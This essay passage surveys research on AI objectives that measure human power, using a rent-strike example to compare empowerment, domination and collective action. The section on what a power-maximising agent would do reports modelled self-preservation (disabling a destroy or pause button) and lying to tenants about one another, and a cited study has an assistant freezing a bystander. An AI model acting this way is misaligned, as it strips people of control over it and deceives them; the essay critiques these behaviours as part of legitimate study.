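Heitzig and Potham proved that their measure is never lower than channel capacity in a one-step choice where the exponent is 1, each outcome is a goal and the person is perfectly rational. The result can fail for real people, who make mistakes. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) worked out a more general connection in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They placed a third quantity, goal revelation, between the two measures. Goal revelation is how much an observer could learn, from what happens, about the goal a person was pursuing.

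If people usually attain their goals, and no outcome satisfies two goals at once, then an observer can usually infer the goal from the outcome. High individual power therefore guarantees a certain amount of goal revelation. And a person's goal can affect the outcome only through what she does, so revelation can't be greater than channel capacity. The order is

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ channel capacity

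Neither step works in reverse. In the paper's first example, a person has four possible goals and three turns. One version of her assistant gives her a board with seven switches and blocks every route to the goals. On each turn she can flip one switch or do nothing, so she has eight options a turn and 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits of channel capacity. The other version freezes the switches and opens the routes. She can then attain any one of the four goals on any one of the three turns, or do nothing, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised her channel capacity would give her the switches, and she would be unable to attain any of her goals.

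A landlord's website might work like the switchboard. A tenant could choose the typeface of her repair request, attach photographs and move it up or down a list, even though nobody in the office read it.

In the second example, someone has rewired an interface. Nine times in ten, the aligned version takes a person to the goal she chose, while the scrambled version takes her to the other goal just as often. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits in both, since an observer who knows about the swap can still infer her goal. Her chance of attaining it drops from 0.9 to 0. The example applies only to people who don't notice the swap or have no time to learn it, since anyone else would soon start choosing the opposite option.

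Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the quantities in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. Channel capacity and goal revelation agreed on the best state 58 percent of the time, and goal revelation and the floor agreed 42 percent of the time. Random picks among 50 states would agree only 2 percent of the time, so this is much stronger agreement than the coin flip they compare it to suggests. The quantities are therefore fairly closely related in these environments, which had no useless switches or swapped signs. The danger is that training an assistant to maximise channel capacity will steer it toward the unusual cases where the measures diverge.

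Claude, an AI model, carried out the paper's derivations and drafted its text under one author's direction. The two examples are small enough to check by hand, and they show that channel capacity is the wrong thing to maximise for a person with definite goals. But both examples involve one person and one assistant, and the chain of inequalities does not yet cover several people.

### Favouring the least powerful

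Heitzig and Potham's third formula combines everyone's individual power into a total:

P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … )

with one term for each person. A person with no power contributes 1 to the sum in brackets, and a person with a great deal contributes almost nothing. The minus sign means that a smaller sum gives a higher total. The quickest way to raise the total is therefore to help whoever has least.

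If two tenants have one bit each and ξ is 1, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so the total is 0. If one of them loses her bit, her term alone is 1, and no gain for the other can bring the total back to 0. With larger values of ξ, one person's last bit outweighs gains to more people. Heitzig and Potham show that it outweighs any gains to k others who start with one bit each if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. For one tenant's last bit to outweigh any gains to nine such neighbours, ξ would have to be at least about 3.3.

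This bias towards equality is deliberately strong. Heitzig and Potham admit that it may look extreme, and defend it by comparing it to a minimum of individual rights. The system then adds up power over time and over possible futures in a similar way, and tends to choose actions that raise the long-term figure. Heitzig and Potham use this to predict how the system would behave. They want it to maximise only softly, sometimes taking lower-scoring actions, because the measure is sure to miss something that matters.

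### Where power-with drops out

Two of Heitzig and Potham's axioms leave no direct place for power-with.

One of them, "Individualism", requires the total to depend only on the individual powers of the people concerned. Ten tenants who trust one another therefore get the same total as ten strangers with the same individual scores in bits. This wouldn't matter much if the individual scores reflected everything the group can do.

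They don't, because of how the first formula treats other people. To find a tenant's chance of getting repairs, the system assumes that she wants repairs, but it averages her neighbours' behaviour over all the goals they might have. Suppose each neighbour has two possible goals, a sound roof and a quiet life, and would withhold rent only for the first. The system then gives each neighbour a 0.5 chance of joining a strike, even if all ten tenants in fact want the roof mended and would strike for it, because averaging discards the fact that they share a goal.

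Heitzig and Potham use this averaging because they think that people's goals change and that nobody can identify them reliably from behaviour, so they don't want a powerful system to act on its guesses about what people want. The worry is reasonable, but the result is that the system evaluates each person without specifying the purposes of the people around them.

Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative in a footnote, which is to define the power of any group by its ability to attain collective goals and base the total on the powers of all groups. Six tenants who pursue repairs together are certain to get them, so the group would score well even if each member scored badly. They do not develop this. Ten tenants form 1,013 groups of two or more, and the system would need a model of how each group behaves when it has a common goal. If the model assumes that any six people can coordinate,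 ten strangers get the same score as a tenants' association. If it doesn't, somebody has to estimate how likely these particular people are to coordinate, which is what Lukes and Arendt disagreed about.

### The tenants in bits

Heitzig and Potham's formula is simple enough to apply to a rent strike, though they do not discuss one. Suppose each tenant has two possible goals. One, such as the building standing, is already attained and stays attained whatever happens. The other is a dry flat. With the exponent set to 2 and no discounting, a tenant with chance p of getting a dry flat has log₂(1 + p²) bits.

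Start with tenants who have promised one another nothing, so each of the others joins with chance 0.5. A tenant who withholds rent gets repairs if at least five of her nine neighbours do the same, and the chance of that is exactly 0.5. She has log₂(1.25), or 0.32 bits. (The landlord evicts a tenant who strikes alone, but here she would be alone only one time in 512, so the calculation ignores this.)

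Suppose an AI assistant can arrange a private deal for each tenant, in which the landlord agrees to seal her ceiling if she asks, provided that she never joins a strike. He keeps his word with probability 0.9. Each tenant then has log₂(1.81), or 0.86 bits. A system with this objective would choose the deals, even though they end the tenants' ability to act together.

Suppose instead that the assistant helps the tenants exchange pledges, and each neighbour then joins the strike with probability 0.9. The probability that at least five join is 0.999, so each tenant has almost exactly one bit, and the pledges score higher than the deals. They would still score higher if each neighbour joined with probability 0.7, because the strike would still be slightly more reliable than the landlord.

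| Situation | Chance of a dry flat if she tries | Power, in bits | Power if keeping the leak is also a possible goal | Channel capacity, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledges | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Private deals for all ten | 0.9 | 0.86 | 1.49 | 0.76 |
| Pledges | 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.00 | less than 0.01 |

All ten tenants are in the same position in each row, so the rows rank in the same order by building total as by individual score. If only one tenant took a deal, the total would fall slightly (with ξ = 1), because her neighbours would have one fewer possible striker.

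The fourth column shows how much the results depend on the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham want the list to cover anything a person might desire, and somebody might want the leak to stay. Under the private deals, a tenant who wants that just doesn't ask for the repair. Under the pledges, she can hardly prevent the repair, because the others will strike without her. Once the list includes this goal, the deals score higher than even a well-organised strike. The example is far-fetched, but the reason is general. When people settle something together, none of them can bring about or prevent the result alone, so by this measure each has less power over it than she would have over a private arrangement.

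Channel capacity has the same bias in a stronger form. When the neighbours are reliable, the roof will almost certainly be mended whether or not a particular tenant withholds her rent, so her choice carries hardly any information about the outcome. Her channel capacity would be a full bit only if exactly five neighbours were sure to strike and the other four sure to pay. Dahl's measure has the same problem with a strike of seven. Heitzig and Potham's formula at least gives the tenant a higher score when she lives among people who will help her.

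### Promises, bullying and shared ends

Their formula therefore reflects other people's predictable help, because its model of human behaviour depends on the state of the world, and that state changes when nine neighbours make pledges. Heitzig and Potham also allow the model to include social norms and what people expect of one another. So a system with this objective might have good reason to help tenants meet, keep a list of pledges or hold the rent until six people have paid in. Arendt thought that promises keep power in existence between meetings, and the formula captures part of that idea.

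However, neighbours can also be predictable because they are afraid. If two men threaten to beat anyone who breaks the strike, the chance of joining may also be 0.9, and the tenant who wants repairs has the same one bit. Allen's definition would distinguish volunteers, who have power-with, from people who obey out of fear. Adding "staying out of the strike" to the list of goals would capture some of this difference, because the frightened neighbours would score lower than volunteers who are free to change their minds. The scores would still not reflect the volunteers' agreement with the aim.

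Some tenants may also value the strike for its own sake, because they get to know one another and would rather have a roof they won together than one the landlord gave them as a favour. If a goal is only a state of the roof, the two cases are identical. The version that counts each course of events as a goal distinguishes "dry through a strike" from "dry through a private deal". Before anyone has pledged, a tenant who could still try either route would have log₂(2.06), or 1.04 bits, against 0.86 bits if the deal closed off the strike. The system would then have an incentive to keep the strike possible. But it would treat that goal like any other course of events, and as something that one tenant might want for herself.

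Forming a shared goal is even harder to include. Suppose the tenants go to the laundry room to complain about the leak and come out wanting to buy the building together. The list of goals had to cover every possible state from the start, so it already included owning the building before anyone had thought of it, and the meeting adds no new goal. The meeting can raise a tenant's score only by changing what the system predicts her neighbours will do. The system can take into account any promises they have made, but if they have only discovered that they want the same thing, it still averages over their possible goals and her score does not change.

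Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course, in which the system gradually learns which goals people have and gives those more weight. If it did this for the neighbours too, it could detect that all ten tenants now want to buy the building. But it would be acting on its beliefs about what people want, which the original design avoids because such beliefs are often wrong.

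## Empowering people and preventing domination as aims for AI

People might set two aims for AI. One is to increase what people can do, as Heitzig and Potham propose. The other is to ensure that no one, including AI systems and their owners, holds unchecked power over anyone else. Republicans such as Philip Pettit would call this preventing domination.

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) argues that power-to and power-over raise different moral questions. He thinks it is good to give people more power-to as long as they don't harm others with it, and that the main difficulty is sharing it fairly. Power-over gives the people subject to it grounds to object even when its holder uses it well. It can make them less free, it puts them below someone who ought to be their equal, and it may take away their say in the rules they live under. To answer these objections fully,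 those who hold power must use it for good ends (Lazar's "what" standard), follow proper procedures (the "how" standard), and have the authority to use it (the "who" standard).

Lazar gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Apple and Google decided that contact-tracing apps on their phones would use a decentralised system, which protected privacy but could not support the work of human contact tracers. He objects that this decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries, whether or not the companies balanced privacy and public health correctly.

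### Either aim without the other

Suppose a company gives every tenant in a city a free AI assistant that explains leases, writes letters and tracks who has pledged to join a rent strike. With its help, tenants across the city get their landlords to mend roofs. But the company can change the assistant's advice or withdraw the assistant at any time, and no court or regulator could stop it. The tenants can do far more than before, but by republican standards the company dominates them, even though it has never used this power against them.

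Suppose that another city bans such assistants, requires a hearing before every eviction, and lets tenants vote on any automated system a landlord wants to install. If the landlord of our ten tenants then goes bankrupt, nobody can mend their roof, even though they are not under anyone's unchecked power.

A human-empowerment objective may miss the danger in the first city because it works with probabilities. If the system estimates a one in a thousand chance that the company will withdraw the assistant, each tenant's score hardly changes. Lazar describes three views of freedom that help explain the disagreement. On the simplest view, people are free if nobody interferes with them. A more complex view also counts the risk of interference, and the republican view objects to the mere possibility of arbitrary interference. Heitzig and Potham's measure is closest to the view that counts risk. A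 republican would reply that, however small the risk, tenants who depend on the company have a reason to stay on good terms with it and may hesitate to criticise it.

No law could satisfy the republican completely, because almost any interference is possible, and someone who cares only about risk can raise this as an objection. But judging by risk alone requires estimating what a company will do in ten years, which is hard. Lazar notes that Twitter's change of leadership in 2022 showed how easily the intentions behind a platform can change.

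### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant can also make one person more able by making another less able. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a manager whose AI assistant keeps reserving the few meeting rooms. The assistant can do this without knowing that anyone else wants the rooms. They call the person who loses out a bystander, meaning someone the assistant affects while serving somebody else.

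Yang and colleagues studied the problem in simulated five-by-five grids containing walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal square, and a new goal appeared elsewhere when they reached it. For both of them, the researchers estimated how much information their actions carried about the state of the world three steps later. This is the information carried by the actions they actually took, whereas channel-capacity empowerment is the maximum their actions could carry. If a box blocks every way out of a corner, for instance, a bystander there ends up in the same place whatever it does, so its actions carry no information. The researchers counted a bystander as disempowered if its total was lower with the trained assistant than with an assistant that acted at random.

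They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. No assistant got any reward for what happened to the bystander. These are the shares of layouts in which the bystander was worse off, with 100 layouts in each row:

| What the assistant could do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal |
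|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In the last row, the goal-serving assistant froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to do this, because its calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random. In other layouts, an assistant stayed on the bystander's goal, or built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it.

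The experiment shows that an assistant's objective can greatly change what happens to other people, even in the same surroundings. The percentages are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues count any drop, however small, as disempowerment, so an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it hurt them would score 50 percent. Only the 96 percent figure is far above that. Comparing the trained assistant with a random one is also odd. In one layout the bystander starts behind a box in a corner, and the trained assistant leaves the bystander there. This counts as disempowerment because random moves would sometimes have freed the bystander, who would have been just as stuck with no assistant at all. The simulated people also never adapted to the assistant, whereas real colleagues would complain if they lost their meeting rooms.

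Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding an assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They looked at 106 layouts in which an assistant whose reward depended only on the user had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. Somebody therefore has to decide how much less help the user should get in order to protect bystanders.

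A republican would also notice that the assistant in the last row of the table could freeze the bystander at any moment, and so had the most power over it, yet this row has the lowest rate of disempowerment under one of the two objectives. This is possible because the measure records only what an assistant does to people, and not everything it is free to do to them.

### Disempowerment in conversation

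Most people use AI by talking to it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. They could seldom tell from a transcript what someone's values were, so they mainly looked for conversations that had the potential to cause one of these effects. The potential to distort beliefs is severe when an assistant confirms a user's belief in a government plot against him. The potential to distort values is severe when a user systematically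 leaves moral judgements to the assistant, and the potential to distort actions is severe when he hands over many decisions across different parts of his life.

Severe potential was rare. The most common form, distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant that had a hundred million conversations a day would still have 76,000 of this kind. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5 percent of those about health, and under 1 percent of those about software, which made up some 40 percent of use.

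Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, which some showed by acting on them. In 0.018 percent, users had taken actions that did not fit their values. Some had sent messages the assistant wrote for them and later regretted it, with comments such as "It wasn't me." Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since people who regret something may never return to say so. But classification errors could have made the measured rates too high. Over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, and when a problem occurs once in a thousand conversations, a few false positives can greatly inflate its measured rate.

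Sharma and colleagues say that their definition of disempowerment concerns outcomes, not capacities. Suppose a tenant has an assistant write all her letters to her landlord, and each expresses exactly what she means. She is not disempowered in their sense, even if she could no longer write one herself. They also say that a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. By the same reasoning, a tenant who clearly sees that her landlord can evict her, and sensibly keeps quiet, is not disempowered. We can therefore learn from the study whether an assistant misleads people or takes over their decisions, but very little about the power anyone has over them.

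In a separate set of rated conversations, users approved of those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than average. Such conversations also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed.

### Feeling more able

Ethnographers have found that regular users often feel more powerful. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore during 2025, interviewing them in their homes and offices. Google paid for the study. Participants most often reported that AI had made them better able to shape their lives. They said they finished tasks faster, thought more clearly, understood their feelings or dealt better with other people. Fewer felt better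 able to deal with institutions, but one father said he could now judge whether the clinicians treating his autistic son knew what they were talking about.

These feelings persisted after serious failures. A business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting it failed, and she had to prepare the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her with more important things, including leaving a religious cult.

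Beacock and colleagues report that participants felt more capable personally, but their sense that they could affect systems or bring about collective change stayed flat or declined. A Berlin actor described "a feeling of powerlessness" about AI's effect on society. The participants with the least stable lives tended to report the largest personal gains. One woman, who had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends, said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT".

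The study recruited daily users, so it does not cover people who tried a chatbot and gave up, and its 51 participants cannot represent three countries. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory. Still, the finding suggests a danger that measuring each person's empowerment separately would miss. If each of the ten tenants takes her worries about the roof to a chatbot, all of them may feel better prepared to deal with the landlord, but none will learn that her nine neighbours have the same worries.

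Together with the ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study, it also suggests that designers can't find out whether an assistant empowers people just by asking them. The tenant who says she can now deal with the landlord should be able to point to something she has done, preferably without the assistant.

### What a power-maximising agent would do

Heitzig and Potham tried to predict how a system with their objective would behave, using small mathematical models of one person and one machine. Many of the results are attractive. The system would not offer people too many options, since people choose badly from long menus. With the recommended exponent of 2, someone who is ten times as likely to pick the option she wants as each of the others would get a menu of nine. She would still pick wrongly 44 percent of the time, so she might prefer a shorter menu when mistakes are serious. The system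 would also make binding commitments about its own behaviour, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

The system would sometimes check an order before obeying it. Suppose a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, and the discount factor for delay is 0.99 per step. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, the system should then ask her to confirm once, which raises her discounted chance of getting what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking her to confirm a second time would lower it slightly.

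Its response to being switched off is more troubling. In their model, a person has one button that pauses the system until she restarts it and another that destroys it, but the system can disable either. It usually disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently. It leaves the pause button working unless it estimates that she is too likely to pause or destroy it, or that a pause would reduce her power too much. The more she relies on the system, the more power she loses during a pause, so people might have the least control over the systems they depend on most.

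By Lazar's criteria, such a system would have power over people. He thinks a system very likely has this power if it can substantially affect someone, could have acted differently, and is not under anyone else's effective control.

Heitzig and Potham also suspect, but have not proved, that the system might mislead people about one another in situations where they would do badly if they knew what others will do. For example, suppose each of ten tenants wants repairs but expects to strike alone, so nobody strikes. An assistant tells every tenant that the other nine have pledged to withhold June's rent. This is false when the first tenant hears it, but they all believe it and withhold their rent, and the landlord mends the roof.

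On the assumptions used earlier, in which the system assigns a 0.5 probability to each neighbour wanting repairs, the lie raises each tenant's power from 0 to 0.32 bits. Yet the tenants have promised one another nothing. Arendt held that people create power only where they use words to disclose realities, and this strike depends on a lie. If two tenants talk about it, they will learn that neither made a pledge. They may then keep striking and make real promises, but they may also stop believing anything they hear about their neighbours.

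### Whether such behaviour is acceptable

The discussion of Held suggested three tests for a powerful helper: whether the person keeps her new abilities without the helper, whether she can refuse its help or leave, and who decides what counts as growth. Heitzig and Potham did not write with these tests in mind.

Their system does not reliably pass the first test. They expect it to teach people useful skills, but it has little reason to prefer teaching a tenant to write letters over writing them for her if it expects to still be available to her next year. They suggest making the system assume that it might start acting at random, or even reducing people's power. It would then have a reason to prepare people to manage without it.

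It fails the second test more clearly. A person can usually pause it but usually cannot get rid of it, and once she relies on it, she may not be able to pause it either.

The system does not push people towards any particular goal, which is an advantage over a helper with firm ideas about how others should live. But somebody still has to choose the list of possible goals and how strongly to protect the person with the least power. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss whether experts or the people affected should settle such questions. Reasonable people disagree about the answers, so experts cannot prove that theirs are correct. Giving everyone affected a say might make the choice legitimate without such proof. Steingrüber and Baum think that expert judgement and democratic procedures may each be insufficient alone, and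 suggest combining them, with safeguards against anyone gaining a monopoly over AI.

Heitzig and Potham defend the worrying behaviour by pointing out that it occurs only when it increases total human power as they measure it, so it is not clear that people should object. Their defence is strongest for self-preservation, because a machine that anyone can destroy gives each person power over everybody who relies on it. Suppose a system runs the pumps that keep the tenants' basement dry, and one tenant comes home drunk and wants to smash it. If the system lets him, he decides for nine other people whether they keep it.

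However, the measure is then both the system's objective and the standard for judging what it does. Heitzig and Potham themselves expect the measure to miss something important. If it does, people may need to destroy a system that wrongly calculates that it is helping them. The case of the drunk tenant is a good reason to require several tenants to agree before anyone can destroy the system, but the system does not need to have the final say.

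The lies are harder to defend, because people cannot contest what they don't know about. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the system for any gap between what people believe about one another and what it predicts they will do. This penalty would also encourage the system to tell people its predictions. The assistant could then truthfully tell the tenants that several neighbours seem willing to strike if others do, which might be enough to get them to meet. Heitzig and Potham also call for independent testing of the whole approach.

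### Rewarding what groups can do

To include power-with, an AI's objective would have to count what people can do together, as Heitzig and Potham briefly suggest. An assistant with such an objective would have a reason to introduce the tenants to one another, even if it could get all ten ceilings sealed through private deals. But it might also have a reason to help the city's landlords keep a blacklist of strikers, since landlords can have power-with too.

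The existing formula gives tenants some protection against this. Its bias towards equality means that three landlords who each go from three bits to four do not make up for one tenant who drops from one bit to none (with the inequality parameter ξ set to 1). Simply adding groups to the total could destroy that protection. Suppose any six of ten landlords can together enforce a blacklist. The landlords form 386 groups of six or more. If each group went from zero bits to one, the sum that the system is designed to keep small would fall by 193, while the tenant's lost bit would raise it by only a half.

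Designers could give groups less weight, but then they would have to say how much less. They could also refuse to count any group ability that reduces what outsiders can do. This would exclude the blacklist, but also the rent strike, because a strike takes away the landlord's ability to leave the roof unrepaired without losing rent. Like Allen's definition of domination, an objective that treats the two differently needs a view of what landlords and tenants owe each other, which counting abilities doesn't provide.

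A more modest addition would count a group's ability only if its members could leave without punishment. This would exclude a strike that two men enforce with threats and give the assistant a reason to protect members who disagree. It would not help people outside the group, such as the family in the basement.

### Agreements that AI drafts

Some researchers have used AI to help groups reach agreement. In 2024 Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements from participants' opinions and criticisms. According to *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), participants often preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Other systems summarise discussions, or select a set of statements that represents the range of opinion. All of these systems need people to contribute each time. Anthis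 and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, wanted to see whether AI agents could take part on people's behalf.

Researchers recruited 746 people in the United States to help divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety. Each participant tried three methods in random order. In one, the participant discussed the budget with four AI agents playing other citizens. In another, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then represented them in such a discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without any discussion. When participants compared their satisfaction with the three methods on a ten-point scale, they gave direct discussion an average of 7.6, the AI representative 6.9 and the single system 6.1. They rated direct discussion and the AI representative about equally fair.

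Anthis and colleagues report that AI representatives closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion. That figure comes from a longer questionnaire. On the ten-point scale, the representatives closed only a little over half of the gap. No participant discussed anything with another human. When asked whether they would prefer an AI representative or a discussion with other humans, people were evenly split.

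Anthis and colleagues also ran nearly 6,000 discussions in which AI models played both the citizens and their representatives. A representative had more influence over the budget if its citizen told it to write longer messages or to cooperate less. If people learned this, discussions might become long and unpleasant, and those who did not learn it would lose influence. In the human study, one participant felt that her agent "was steamrolled". When the simulated groups wrote policy statements instead of dividing a budget, every discussion ended at the earliest possible moment because all the agents already agreed. Agreement may have been easy because a general statement doesn't require anyone to give anything up.

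On Arendt's view of power, whether the tenants make a promise to one another and keep it matters much more than who writes the text. Their pledge would bind them just as well if a lawyer drafted it. Suppose a mediator like Tessler's asks each tenant privately for her opinion, drafts a pledge to withhold June's rent, and revises it until all ten sign. If they understand that they are promising one another, they have begun to act in concert.

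The tenants would still have missed the chance to hear from one another that the laundry-room meeting gave them. The young mother would have told the machine that she is afraid of eviction, and the pledge might include a fund to protect her, but her neighbours would not have heard it from her. In Arendt's terms, the tenants would not have appeared to one another. This could matter in the middle of June if the landlord offers one of them a private deal, because she may find it easier to abandon the other nine if she has seen only their signatures and never met them.

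A budget that AI representatives negotiate is further from acting in concert. The people they represent have promised nothing, and may not know what their agents conceded. The result would more fairly be called a proposal, which those people could then discuss and adopt. Anthis and colleagues similarly recommend using such agents to extend human participation rather than replace it.

### The best case for each aim

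Defenders of empowerment can point to the bankrupt landlord's tenants, who have no oppressor to restrain. An AI system that found them a grant, taught one of them to lay slates or told them that six other buildings had the same problem would help them more than any check on power. Someone who only wants to prevent domination could accept a world in which everyone is equally unable to mend a roof. Lazar also expects AI to give abilities to people who cannot afford professional help, and rules that slowed this would harm those people most.

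The best argument for preventing domination starts from Arendt's observation that rulers need helpers, who may refuse to cooperate. Lazar describes how automated systems let fewer people achieve bigger effects. A bank can already use software to disable a borrower's car as soon as a payment is late, and a landlord with electronic locks could shut a tenant on strike out of their home. If machines replace the helpers, the people subject to power lose a protection that didn't depend on law. Using AI to make individuals more capable may not make up for that loss, particularly if the same company supplies both the AI and the locks.

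A designer could try to serve both aims by increasing people's abilities within a limit that prevents unchecked power. Heitzig and Potham already mention using their measure as a limit on the pursuit of something else, but here the limit would be on power-over. That limit would rule out a system that disables its own off switch, even if the switch sometimes deprives people of help they need.

The limit will sometimes allow damage that the AI could have prevented. Suppose a pipe bursts at three in the morning while the people in the flat are away, and the building's AI system could let a plumber in. If the system needs a tenant's permission, the two floors below may flood before anyone wakes up. If it can open any door whenever it judges there is an emergency, all ten tenants live behind locks that a machine controls. The tenants could let it open doors without asking, as long as it tells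 everyone immediately and any six of them can withdraw the permission. A flat might still flood one night because six tenants had withdrawn it.
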